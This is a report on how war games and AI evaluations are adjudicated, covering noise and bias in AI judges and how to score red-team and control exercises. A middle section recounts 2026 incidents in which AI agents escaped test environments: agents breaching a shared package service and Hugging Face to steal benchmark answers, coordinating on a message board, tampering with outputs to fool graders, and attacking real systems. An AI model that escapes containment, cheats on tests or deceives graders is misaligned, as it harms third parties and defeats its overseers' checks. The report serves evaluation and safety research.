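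These figures leave out luck, because the dice rolls stayed the same. With fresh rolls, up to 38 per cent of outcomes could have changed even under the rulebook (2 × 0.743 × 0.257), more than changed under any judge. As in the boat raid, though, the noise from the dice can be calculated from the rules in advance, while Epstein needed 2,194 repeat rulings to measure the judges' noise.

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5 per cent of the free rulings. Even two identical judges would disagree as often as either disagrees with itself, so Epstein subtracts the average rate at which the two models disagree with themselves. That leaves a difference of about 3 percentage points under either method, and with only nine games he cannot rule out chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because he measured Opus's disagreement with itself while it ran inside an agent program, but made the swap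 with plain calls to the model.

### Forty changed outcomes and a steady pass count

Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under the panel, a difference of only 8. However, the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. Similarly, when Opus ruled freely in the agent program, it changed 47 outcomes but moved the total by only 9.

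The panel and the rulebook produced almost the same pass rates, but they disagreed on the outcome of more than one in ten actions. An auditor who needed only the overall score could therefore use either, but the choice would matter to anyone who needed to know which actions had worked.

Some of the 40 changes were probably noise. Opus's free rulings differed from the rulebook on 12.4 per cent of actions, and Epstein attributes 7.9 points of that to the model's own inconsistency. He ran the panel only once, so its inconsistency is unknown. Removing one of the panel's four members changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, so no single model dominated, but the same four might still rule differently if run again.

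### Fifteen rulings or 190

The published exercise had four main findings, each about how often an event occurred in the nine games. Epstein traced every event to the rulings that could produce it, then worked out how often it would have occurred under each adjudicator.

| Event | Rulings behind it | Games under the rulebook | Games under AI adjudicators, first runs | Games under AI adjudicators, second runs |
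|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody adopts a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| The lab lets outsiders investigate a part it had kept in-house | 76 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 or 7 |
| Investigators admit that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |

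The release condition depends on a resource that builds up over many actions until it crosses a threshold, while the agents' return depends on one particular action succeeding. When Epstein ran four judges a second time, the number of games in which the agents returned changed for all four, rising for one and falling for three. A finding that the agents returned in six games out of nine therefore depends partly on the umpire. Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the quality of the judge.

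An invented example shows why the number of rulings behind a finding matters. Suppose a free judge changes 15 per cent of its rulings on a second run, equally often in each direction. A finding that depends on one ruling then has a 15 per cent chance of changing. Suppose instead that the finding depends on 21 actions, roughly the average per game for the release condition, and each success adds one point towards a threshold. About three of the 21 rulings will change, some adding a point and others removing one. If the total was four points above the threshold, it will fall below it in fewer than one rerun in a hundred.

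If the total had only just reached the threshold, however, it would fall short in nearly 40 per cent of reruns, so the finding would be weaker than one based on a single ruling. The number of rulings is a useful warning only when considered with the margin. This may be why Epstein's table does not fit his rule neatly, since the finding based on 11 rulings moved less than the one based on 15. He calls the rule a hypothesis drawn from four findings, and they can support little more than that.

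### Predictions that failed

The spread of odds within the panel did not predict which outcomes would change. Before seeing the first results, Epstein had written down his predictions, including that a wide spread would mark the hard cases, where changes were more likely. The panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1 per cent of actions when its members nearly agreed, 10.9 per cent when they disagreed moderately and 10.5 per cent when they disagreed widely. The correlation between disagreement and departure was 0.02.

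This result counts against using a panel's disagreement to decide which rulings to distrust. But the test compared the panel with the rulebook, and a panel can depart from a rulebook unanimously because the rulebook is wrong. Someone would have to run the panel again to find out whether disagreement is a sign of an unstable ruling.

Epstein also let the panel members abstain, an idea borrowed from war games in which players may vote "not sure". An answer counted as an abstention if the model put its confidence below 0.4. There were no abstentions in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence was 0.56. The models contradicted themselves on about one free ruling in seven, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. He had also expected some outright refusals, because a model had refused in a pilot, but there were none in 3,421 calls.

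### What the experiment could not measure

The exercise has no correct answers, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. Epstein can therefore show that free judgement was less reproducible, but not that it was less realistic. A semi-rigid judge may just repeat the rulebook's mistakes more consistently. Epstein plans to have two war gamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's rulings. If he picks the 40 at random, their rulings will differ from the rulebook's on only about four, too few to show which is better, so it would be better to choose disputed cases.

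The design also measured the drawbacks of free judgement while offering little opportunity to observe its main benefit, which is ruling on moves that the rules did not foresee. No such move came up, because the rulebook could turn any percentage into a difficulty. And since the players followed a script, they could not respond to a surprising ruling, argue with it or change their plans. Epstein kept the script on purpose, because once players react to different rulings, nobody can tell which later changes the umpire caused. He therefore measured single rulings and not whole games.

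The sample is also small. It consists of nine games from one exercise, much of the same text recurs in them, and two judges are too few to represent AI models in general. Epstein was testing his own organisation's exercise, and his consultancy could gain if more people adopted war-gaming methods. He discloses this and reports the predictions that failed, but an independent test would give more assurance than either.

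### How other AI judges compare

Larger studies confirm that AI judges are noisy, although how noisy depends heavily on the model and the task. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to zero. The main judge changed 4.9 per cent of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the figure ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 per cent across the four judges, although many people believe that a temperature of zero makes verdicts repeatable. Epstein left the temperature at each provider's default, so a lower setting might remove some of the noise he found.

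Ayyagari also saw noise cancel out in totals. The main judge changed many verdicts between runs, but its list of the best models was the same in all ten. For two noisier judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Changing the judge mattered more here than in Epstein's experiment. Of 15 expected rankings of one model above another, 12 held in every run of the main judge but only 8 held for every judge that tested them, which suggests that a judge can be consistent across its own runs and still disagree with other judges. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times to give readers some idea of the noise.

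In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small, older OpenAI models. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority for that question. This measures something different from Epstein's figure for free judges, since two random runs can disagree almost twice as often as one run disagrees with the majority. The order of the two answers also varied between repeats, and one of the models favoured whichever came first. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which human evaluators of generated text were inconsistent in about 20 per cent of comparisons, so human umpires might not do better.

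Asking AI judges to explain their verdicts seems to make them more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation.

None of this shows whether the rulings are correct. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it uses a game with clearer answers. In Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game, a player must roll dice for any risky action. Experienced human game masters checked which of 5,376 invented actions needed a roll, and 22 AI models then ruled on them. On average, the models waived a required roll in 9.26 per cent of cases and demanded an unnecessary one in 0.08 per cent.

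The models waived 3.6 per cent of the required rolls when players simply said what they were attempting. When players added a specious argument, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb, the models waived 17 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 waived 43 per cent. Newer models were not reliably better. Unlike the panel's changes in Epstein's experiment, these errors nearly all favour the player, so they would not cancel out over a long game. Epstein's players followed scripts, so they could not discover which arguments work.

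### AI umpires in real war games

Military users have mostly kept a person in charge of the result. Instructors at the US Army War College revived the free Prussian game with AI help. Thomas Spahr and two colleagues described the trial in War Room, the college's online journal, in September 2025. Students wrote plans for a war over Taiwan, and an AI model compared the two sides' plans and recommended an outcome. The staff gave the model no criteria in this first trial, so it used its own, such as how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness. When large battles resulted, the instructors decided who won and the model filled in the losses. The instructors removed details the model had made up and sometimes changed outcomes to suit the lesson. Spahr and his colleagues call the results "universally positive", which is a fair reason to keep using the method for teaching, but they did not test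 whether the model would recommend the same outcome if given the same plans again.

NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Epstein's comparison. When AI ran an entire war game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a later trial, the staff gave it the rules in a structured format, and its compliance and the clarity of its rulings both improved significantly. The centre gives no figures, but the improvement is consistent with Epstein's result.

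The most ambitious project is Snow Globe, which Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built so that AI could carry out every stage of a war game, including adjudication. After a game with six human players, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, argued that an AI umpire must be able to invent plausible, unplanned events, which they call "hallucination with purpose". An open-ended game does need this, but a model that invents a new event each time will also tend to give different rulings on the same move. The paper reports how satisfied the players were but not how much the rulings varied.

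### Judging a red team's success

Epstein proposes that anyone publishing AI-judged results include an adjudication statement with eight items: the method and how far the judge may depart from its instructions; the exact model, settings and surrounding software; the text of the scoring guide; how often different judges agree; the judge's share of the final score; any human audit; the number of rulings behind each conclusion; and the ruling noise. Evaluators already record most of this, and measuring the noise takes one repeat run. His own statement is incomplete because he did not record the models' exact versions or temperatures and has not yet done a human audit.

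He also suggests letting ordinary software score whatever it can check and leaving only the rest to the judge. If the judge controls 15 per cent of a score, changing the judge can move the score by at most 15 per cent. This approach helps less in a control evaluation, where the judge may decide only whether an attack did serious damage, but the whole result may depend on that decision.

Evidence suggests that safety judges need this scrutiny. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different models gave contrasting verdicts on the same material, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that AI judges do not reliably measure how well models resist attack.

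Repeating a ruling reveals noise but not bias. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how bias distorts a red team's success rate. If *a* is the true rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected score is

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of the attacks on each system correctly. Yet its verdicts give success rates of 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. These figures imply that it counts 76 per cent of successful attacks on the first system as successes, along with 16 per cent of failed ones. For the second system, the shares are 90 and 30 per cent. The two systems are equally safe, but the second looks worse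 because the judge makes different errors on it.

The distortion grows when few attacks succeed, which is the outcome one hopes for in a control evaluation. If 2 per cent of attacks work, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of those but wrongly counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 6.7 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be false.

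Epstein's advice to count rulings needs care here too. More rulings make a total steadier, but they also make it more likely that at least one wrong ruling will contradict a claim that something never happened. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts and all of them fail. If the judge has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly scoring each failure as a success, independently each time, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will report at least one success. Evaluators can easily correct that kind of error, because they will want to examine the few apparent successes anyway. A real success scored as a failure is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check the many attempts scored as failures.

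## AI agents that left the bounds of their tests in 2026

The players in Epstein's experiment followed a script, so they could not surprise anyone. In 2026, unscripted AI agents surprised OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by reaching systems in ways that the evaluators had not intended. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, running commands and using software. Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, not control evaluations. But control evaluations also test a model against safeguards on real computers, so their organisers may have to decide how to count a success outside the rules.

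### Stated rules and enforced limits

A stated rule forbids something, but players can still do it. An enforced limit is built into the environment, such as a computer with no internet connection, and players can't get past it unless they find a way to defeat it. The difference hardly mattered in the older war games, because the umpires carried out the moves. If a Prussian officer ordered a battalion to cross the whole map in one turn, the umpire moved its block only as far as the rules allowed. An AI agent's commands take effect at once, so the agent can break any rule that isn't built into the environment.

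In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking test that neither prohibited agents from attacking outsiders nor blocked them from doing so. AISI says it gave the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the activity within about an hour. The prompts had told the agents to imagine they were experts in a hacking contest. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said that the AI went beyond its assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions" (quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

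AISI later measured how much a ban on internet use reduces attacks, using simulated software projects outside the agent's task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions neither allowed nor prohibited internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The ban cut attacks about thirtyfold. Even at the lower rate, a test with 122 independent runs would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one attack.

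In cases that AISI selected because violations were likely, the model always considered what the task allowed in its written reasoning. It tried to ask permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

OpenAI enforced a limit on its agents, but they got past it. In July 2026 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. (The exercise in Epstein's experiment was based on this incident.) The test was ExploitGym, an 898-task benchmark from several universities. In each task, a model must turn a reported flaw in real software into a working attack (Willison, 2026). OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, without the safeguards on its public products, to measure the most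 the models could do.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had assumed that agents would work on their own tasks in isolated environments, with no direct internet connection. But many agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. During training in May, agents started leaving one another messages there, and some used the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of it. OpenAI closed that route, but from 8 July agents used another previously unknown flaw in the same service to get out. They found other people's login details exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break into that company. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates their entry into Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July and says that the company cut them off on 13 July.

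OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm well before that, on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that the run need not stop. The team had to judge the matter during the run, as an umpire does in a war game, and it judged badly. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, staff discovered the takeover and shut the service down, but testing resumed two days later. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, though such a monitor is easier to design once one knows what to look for.

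OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report (METR, 2026) likewise describes agents coordinating the attack through a shared message board.

After the incident, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, stopped training and using the research model, and removed the package service from the agents' environment. It also wrote a new test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so this result seems consistent with AISI's. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the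 instructions may account for only part of the drop.

### Anthropic's agents on real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned the transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and found four.

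The evaluators had wrongly told the models that they were in "a simulation without internet access", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Next Web. One model published a malicious software package, another attacked third-party systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four runs.

An agent that takes a real website for part of a simulation is making the same mistake as the evaluators. Anthropic tested whether this fully explained the attacks by editing a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. According to its assessment, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still attacked. Anthropic also notes that the models kept working on the assigned exercise, did not hide their actions, and sometimes tried to end the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out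 a cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from the company's recent internal evaluations. The search found no case of a model breaking out where Anthropic had used its own software to isolate it. Models had taken advantage of various configuration errors but had not compromised any outside system. Anthropic also added a program that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The program blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This restores the role of the war-game umpire, who rules on an order before it becomes a move, and the program can make mistakes as an umpire can. Cutting off the internet is more reliable, but it shrinks the permitted attack set. A test without live access can't show what an agent would do with it, unless the evaluators build a convincing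 imitation, as AISI did with its simulated software projects.

### AISI's network with a way round the outer defences

In December 2026, AISI published the results of a test that involved no escape. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route through a carefully designed network where nobody had planted one. Agents started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems.

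AISI had assumed that the agents would need to break into the outward-facing systems before they could reach protected internal services. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the institute's disclosure that a network configuration error let them skip this step. AISI still scored the runs as solved. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

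Counting these runs as wins is reasonable. According to Zorz, the agents received only an objective, so they broke no rule about which route to take. Real networks contain configuration errors too, and finding one is part of the skill that AISI was testing. But an agent that used the error skipped a stage of the attack, so the score does not establish that the models could have got in from the starting position AISI had planned. Twelve successes are no stronger evidence of that than one, because every run had the same error, just as all the CSIS games shared a model of attacks on airfields. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is sounder, provided that the older model could have used the same shortcut and still failed.

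AISI listed the error among the test's limitations, which also included the absence of human defenders on the network and a usual Windows protection that AISI had switched off for technical reasons. Correcting the error and repeating the 12 runs would cost only about $2,000 in model usage, at the median price of $168 for a successful run.

### Why an agent may ignore both the spirit and the boundary

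The spirit of a test is what it is meant to measure, and its boundary is the limit within which the agent is supposed to act. An agent can violate one without the other. If it finds the answer in a file that the evaluators left in its environment, it violates the spirit but stays inside the boundary. Claude crossed the boundary when it attacked real systems that it had been told were simulated, though it was doing largely the kind of work the test asked for. The agents that entered Hugging Face violated both the spirit and the boundary of their test.

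OpenAI's report traces this behaviour partly to training, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model.

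Tasks that may be impossible make the problem worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had not been solved by any model OpenAI tried. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. In AISI's July test, errors in the set-up led some agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. But DataCentreNews UK reports that other agents went out of bounds even though they had a valid route, so fixing the tasks would not be enough to prevent this.

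Human players also bend rules, as Prussian officers did, but they have reasons to stop that a score does not capture. When Van Riper thought the control cell had ruined his exercise, he stepped down and wrote a report instead of breaking into the computers that calculated the losses. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, tampered with their own outputs and messages to try to convince the automated graders that they had not cheated, though none of the attempts that OpenAI found changed the records that its graders and monitors saw.

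In a control evaluation, a model that plays the red team has to attack the safeguards as hard as it can while leaving alone the software that runs the exercise. This is awkward because both may look to the model like obstacles to winning.

### Void, win or separate record?

The argument for voiding an out-of-bounds success is that it does not measure the ability being tested. ExploitGym is meant to show whether a model can develop an attack itself, and a stolen answer cannot show that. Evaluators also have to decide how to score the voided tasks. Suppose a model solves 500 of the 898 tasks properly, steals the answers to 100 more and fails the other 298. Without voiding, it scores 67 per cent. If the evaluators count the stolen answers as failures, it scores 56 per cent. If they drop those 100 tasks, it scores 63 per cent, which overstates its ability because agents are most likely to cheat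 on tasks they would otherwise fail.

Even the 56 per cent would be misleading on its own. To steal the answers, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and broke into a real company, which is strong evidence of the ability that ExploitGym measures. Voiding a test also has the same drawback as the umpire's ruling in the war game before Midway, when he declared the American carriers' attack impossible and replayed the turn. Evaluators who rerun a test until the agent stays within bounds discard the evidence that it can leave them.

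The argument for counting the success as a win is that an AI working against its overseers would not stay within the bounds of an exercise. This argument is strongest when the route the AI used also exists outside the test. The package service was part of the environment in which OpenAI trained and tested its models, so the escape was a real failure of containment, however the benchmark should be scored. An agent that wins by altering a scoring program that exists only in the test reveals a fault in the test but very little about the safeguards. Automatically counting every success as a win is also dangerous in training, because it rewards cheating.

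Recording the success separately shows both how well the agent did the task and how often it left the bounds. But it takes more work, because somebody has to establish how the agent reached each answer. Evaluators would have to do this often. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI notes that the line is hard to draw in training, since a good agent should often find unexpected shortcuts.

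The evaluators mixed these approaches. AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as wins and published the error alongside them. OpenAI classed the search for answers at Hugging Face as cheating in its report, and its new test measures attacks on outside infrastructure as a separate result. AISI's simulations do the same for attacks on software projects. These tests are safer than waiting for another accident, but they do not show how much of an earlier score the agents earned honestly. Any count of out-of-bounds successes is probably also too low, because some agents try to hide them and OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced it.

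## How to write rules that do not hide attacks

When an AI agent breaks out of its test, evaluators at least see an attack they had not planned for, but nobody sees an attack that the rules keep out of an exercise. Organisers cannot allow everything, so they need to work out what each exclusion hides and record it.

### What leaving out an attack does to the result

Let *U* be the set of all attacks that a real attacker could make, and *P* the permitted attack set, which is part of *U*. For each attack *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the defence fails against it. Then

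max *f*(*x*) over *P* ≤ max *f*(*x*) over *U*

The strongest attack in *P* also belongs to *U*, so the strongest attack in *U* does at least as well against the defence. If the exercise scores the permitted attacks correctly, it can therefore understate how badly the defence does in the worst case, but it cannot overstate it. A defence that fails 10 per cent of the time against the strongest permitted attack fails at least 10 per cent of the time against the strongest possible attack.

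A scoring rule that overrates a permitted attack can push the reported worst case above the true one. This probably happened in the Japanese war games before Midway, when the dice gave level bombers nine hits.

In an invented example, an organiser has to choose between two defences and knows of three attacks. The table shows how often each defence fails.

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
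| First | 5% | 15% |
| Second | 10% | 20% |
| Third | 60% | 25% |
| Worst of all three | 60% | 25% |
| Worst of the first two | 10% | 20% |

When all three attacks are allowed, B is the better choice. If the rules exclude the third attack, A looks twice as good as B, and the organiser installs a defence that fails 60 per cent of the time against an attack nobody tried. The comparison favours A even though both defences faced the same rules, because those rules exclude the attack that exposes A's weakness.

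Averages are harder to interpret, because leaving out an attack can raise or lower them. A's average failure rate over the three attacks is 25 per cent. It drops to 7.5 per cent without the third attack and rises to 35 per cent without the first.

The organiser may have good reasons to think that few real attackers could manage the third attack. Suppose a real attacker can use it with probability *q* and otherwise falls back on the second. Defence A then fails 10 + 50*q* per cent of the time and defence B 20 + 5*q* per cent. These rates are equal when *q* is 10/45, or about 0.22, so A is better only if *q* is below about 22 per cent. Calling the attack "unrealistic" is not enough to justify choosing A, so an organiser who wants to exclude it should be ready to defend an estimate of *q* below that threshold.

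### When three umpires beat a rule

Somebody also has to score the attacks that the rules allow. Where a computer cannot settle the outcome, that takes a rule or an umpire. Suppose the score is an estimate, in percentage points, of the chance that the defence fails. If several umpires rule independently and the organisers average their scores, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance ÷ number of umpires

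The bias is the average error, which stays the same however many umpires there are. The variance is the square of the noise. (Noise here means the standard deviation of an umpire's scores, in points, rather than the share of rulings that change.)

Suppose a fixed rule has a bias of 10 points and no noise, while free umpires have a bias of 2 points and independent noise of 15. The rule's squared error is always 10² = 100. Averaging two umpires' scores gives a higher expected squared error, 2² + 15² ÷ 2 = 116.5, but averaging three brings it below the rule's, to 2² + 15² ÷ 3 = 79.

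This assumes that the umpires make their mistakes independently. If a share *s* of the variance comes from mistakes that they all make together, perhaps because they read the same misleading briefing, averaging cannot reduce that share. The expected squared error becomes

bias² + *s* × variance + (1 − *s*) × variance ÷ number of umpires

The table shows what this does to the example. The rule's figure is 100 throughout.

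| Umpires | Independent | A fifth of the variance shared | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 229 | 229 |
| 2 | 116.5 | 139 | 173 |
| 3 | 79 | 109 | 154 |
| 4 | 60 | 94 | 145 |
| 10 | 26.5 | 67 | 128 |

If the umpires share a fifth of the variance, the organisers need four umpires instead of three to beat the rule. No panel, however large, beats it once the umpires share more than about 43 per cent of the variance.

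AI umpires are easy to add but probably hard to make independent. Epstein reached all four models on his panel through a single service, and he acknowledges that a fault in that service could have affected every member. Asking one model the same question ten times is weaker than using a panel, because averaging the answers removes the model's noise but not its bias. Agreement between umpires also doesn't prove that they are accurate. Epstein cites Roy and colleagues, who found that judges can agree closely and still be easy to exploit.

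The numbers in the example are invented, and real organisers seldom know their own bias. They can measure noise by asking for repeat rulings, but to measure bias they need some true answers. They could, for example, take attacks whose outcomes a computer has already settled, hide those outcomes while the umpires score the attacks, score the same attacks by the rule, and then compare both sets of scores with the outcomes. The method is imperfect because outcomes that a computer can settle may be easier to judge than the rest.

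The comparison changes when the rule cannot represent an attack, because the attack then scores zero by default. For the third attack on defence A, that score is wrong by 60 points. The squared error is 3,600, compared with 229 for a single umpire in the example, so even a rough ruling on a new kind of attack is much better than none.

Noise also exaggerates the worst result when organisers pick it from many scores. Suppose ten attacks each succeed 30 per cent of the time, and one unbiased umpire with noise of 15 points scores each of them. The highest score will be about 53 per cent on average, because picking the highest favours scores that err upwards. Averaging the scores of three independent umpires for each attack reduces this to about 43 per cent. Organisers can correct for the remaining error by having new umpires score the apparent worst attack and using only their scores for it.

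### Four ways an attack disappears

An attack can drop out of the results at four points, and an auditor needs to look for each in a different place.

| How it disappears | What happens | Example | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The rules or the control cell refuse the move | Red's sarin attack in Millennium Challenge 2002 | The rule, or the request and the refusal |
| Impossible to represent | The model cannot produce the attack's effect | Long-range torpedo salvos in the Liverpool convoy games | Nothing in the record of play |
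| Unscored | The attack happens but nobody works out the damage | Terrorist attacks in Millennium Challenge 2002 | An attack with no consequences |
| Overruled | An adjudicator replaces the result | *Akagi*'s sinking in the Japanese games before Midway | Two results, if somebody kept the first |

A single ruling can both overrule a result and forbid a move. In the war games before Midway, the umpire who moved the American carriers overruled a result by forbidding the move that had produced it.

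Organisers can do all of this on purpose. In 2017, Downes-Martin and colleagues gathered experienced war gamers at a meeting of the Military Operations Research Society and asked eight of them how they would design a game to deceive a decision maker. Their suggestions cover all four ways. They would draw the game's boundaries to exclude rival options, for example by leaving cyber attacks out of a game about missile targeting. They would also omit critical elements or adjust the physical data, put advocates of the idea under test on the adjudication team, and collect data unevenly. They would leave inconvenient play out of the report, which could hide even a correctly scored attack.

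Honest designers can get the same result without noticing. Weuve and colleagues warn that a model draws players towards the things it handles well and away from the rest. They also describe controllers who dismiss a problem without writing anything down, which can allow an unrealistic move or block a realistic one. They suggest asking whether the game's objectives require each limit. This still allows narrow games, since an organiser may reasonably want to test only military options in a crisis that diplomats would normally handle first.

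The scope of an exercise can exclude more attacks than any of its written rules. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams look for flaws in the model and neglect the software, people and institutions around it. If an exercise includes only the model, the red team cannot attack through these other routes, even though no one decided to forbid it.

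Some attacks are missing only because nobody thought of them. The rules don't directly cause this, but the organisers may. In the presentation *Wargaming and red-teaming*, Zwarts (2025), head of war gaming research at RAND Europe, includes this in a list of common problems: "we dictate much of what will happen just by producing the briefing." She recommends making red teams compete and comparing their approaches, which gives the organisers a range of options instead of one team's favourite.

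### Matching the method to the purpose

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tries out new ideas for the US Marines, chooses how to adjudicate a game based on the game's purpose. Philip Dupree, a retired navy captain who works there, explained its scheme at the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues recorded. The scheme defines a capability as a piece of equipment or a unit, and a concept as a way of using it.

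| Type of game | Capability and concept | Product | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Both unknown | Observations | Illustrative |
| Explore | Both vary | A hypothesis | Illustrative |
| Research | One varies, the other stays fixed | A theory | Comparative |
| Test | Both fixed | A recommendation | Granular |

Illustrative adjudication needs only plausible outcomes. Comparative adjudication must be accurate enough to show which of two options does better, and granular adjudication must support exact figures. The laboratory seldom runs test games, and those it runs are small. When a sponsor wants exact figures, the laboratory usually passes the work to specialists in modelling or experiments. Dupree said that a number from a game is "meaningless" without an account of the game's context and how tightly the organisers controlled it.

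The laboratory used two of these types to study the same new unit, the Marine Littoral Regiment. With an explore game called Ender's Shadow, it found missions for the regiment that nobody had considered. It used a research game, Ender's Rise, to examine how the regiment could move and survive, which depended on how well the enemy understood what it was seeing. No existing rule covered the enemy's understanding, so the staff invented a score for it and used that to decide each attack on a target. Their solution is a good model for staff in a control exercise who have found a new kind of attack and need to score it consistently.

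Dupree calls the scheme imperfect. It covers how detailed the adjudication should be, but not how much freedom adjudicators should have. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023), a guide to games about changing people's behaviour, fills this gap by recommending freer methods for messy problems and more rigid ones for clearly bounded problems. It also suggests a mixed method in which a rule gives a provisional result, which the players and experts then debate.

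In a control exercise, the safeguards are the capability and the way staff use them is the concept. A first attempt to find out how an AI might defeat a new safeguard is a discover or explore game, while a comparison of two safeguards is a research game. Deciding whether to rely on a safeguard requires a test. Problems arise when organisers run a discover or explore game and report the result as if it came from a test.

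### A procedure for control exercises

The procedure below has two stages. In the first, the red team and the umpires can use their own judgement. In the second, the organisers freeze the rules and compare safeguards. A log covers both stages, and the organisers reopen the rules on a date set in advance.

The guidance on logging comes mainly from *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011), which describes how a US Army laboratory handled overrides in a two-week simulated invasion with 496 participants. The table shows which steps war gamers already recommend and which are new proposals.

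| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Let Red propose any attack, and judge it freely | Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence on messy problems |
| Have umpires score separately and reveal their scores together | Tom Mouat's war-gaming guidance, cited by Epstein |
| Freeze the rules before comparing safeguards, but let Red keep choosing its attacks | Adapted from the Marine Corps scheme in Burns and colleagues |
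| Log every request for an override, with the decision | Guidance from Yanoschik |
| Log refused moves too, and report them as untested | New proposal |
| Rotate adjudicators between games | Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence |
| Use one panel for all the safeguards in a comparison | New proposal |
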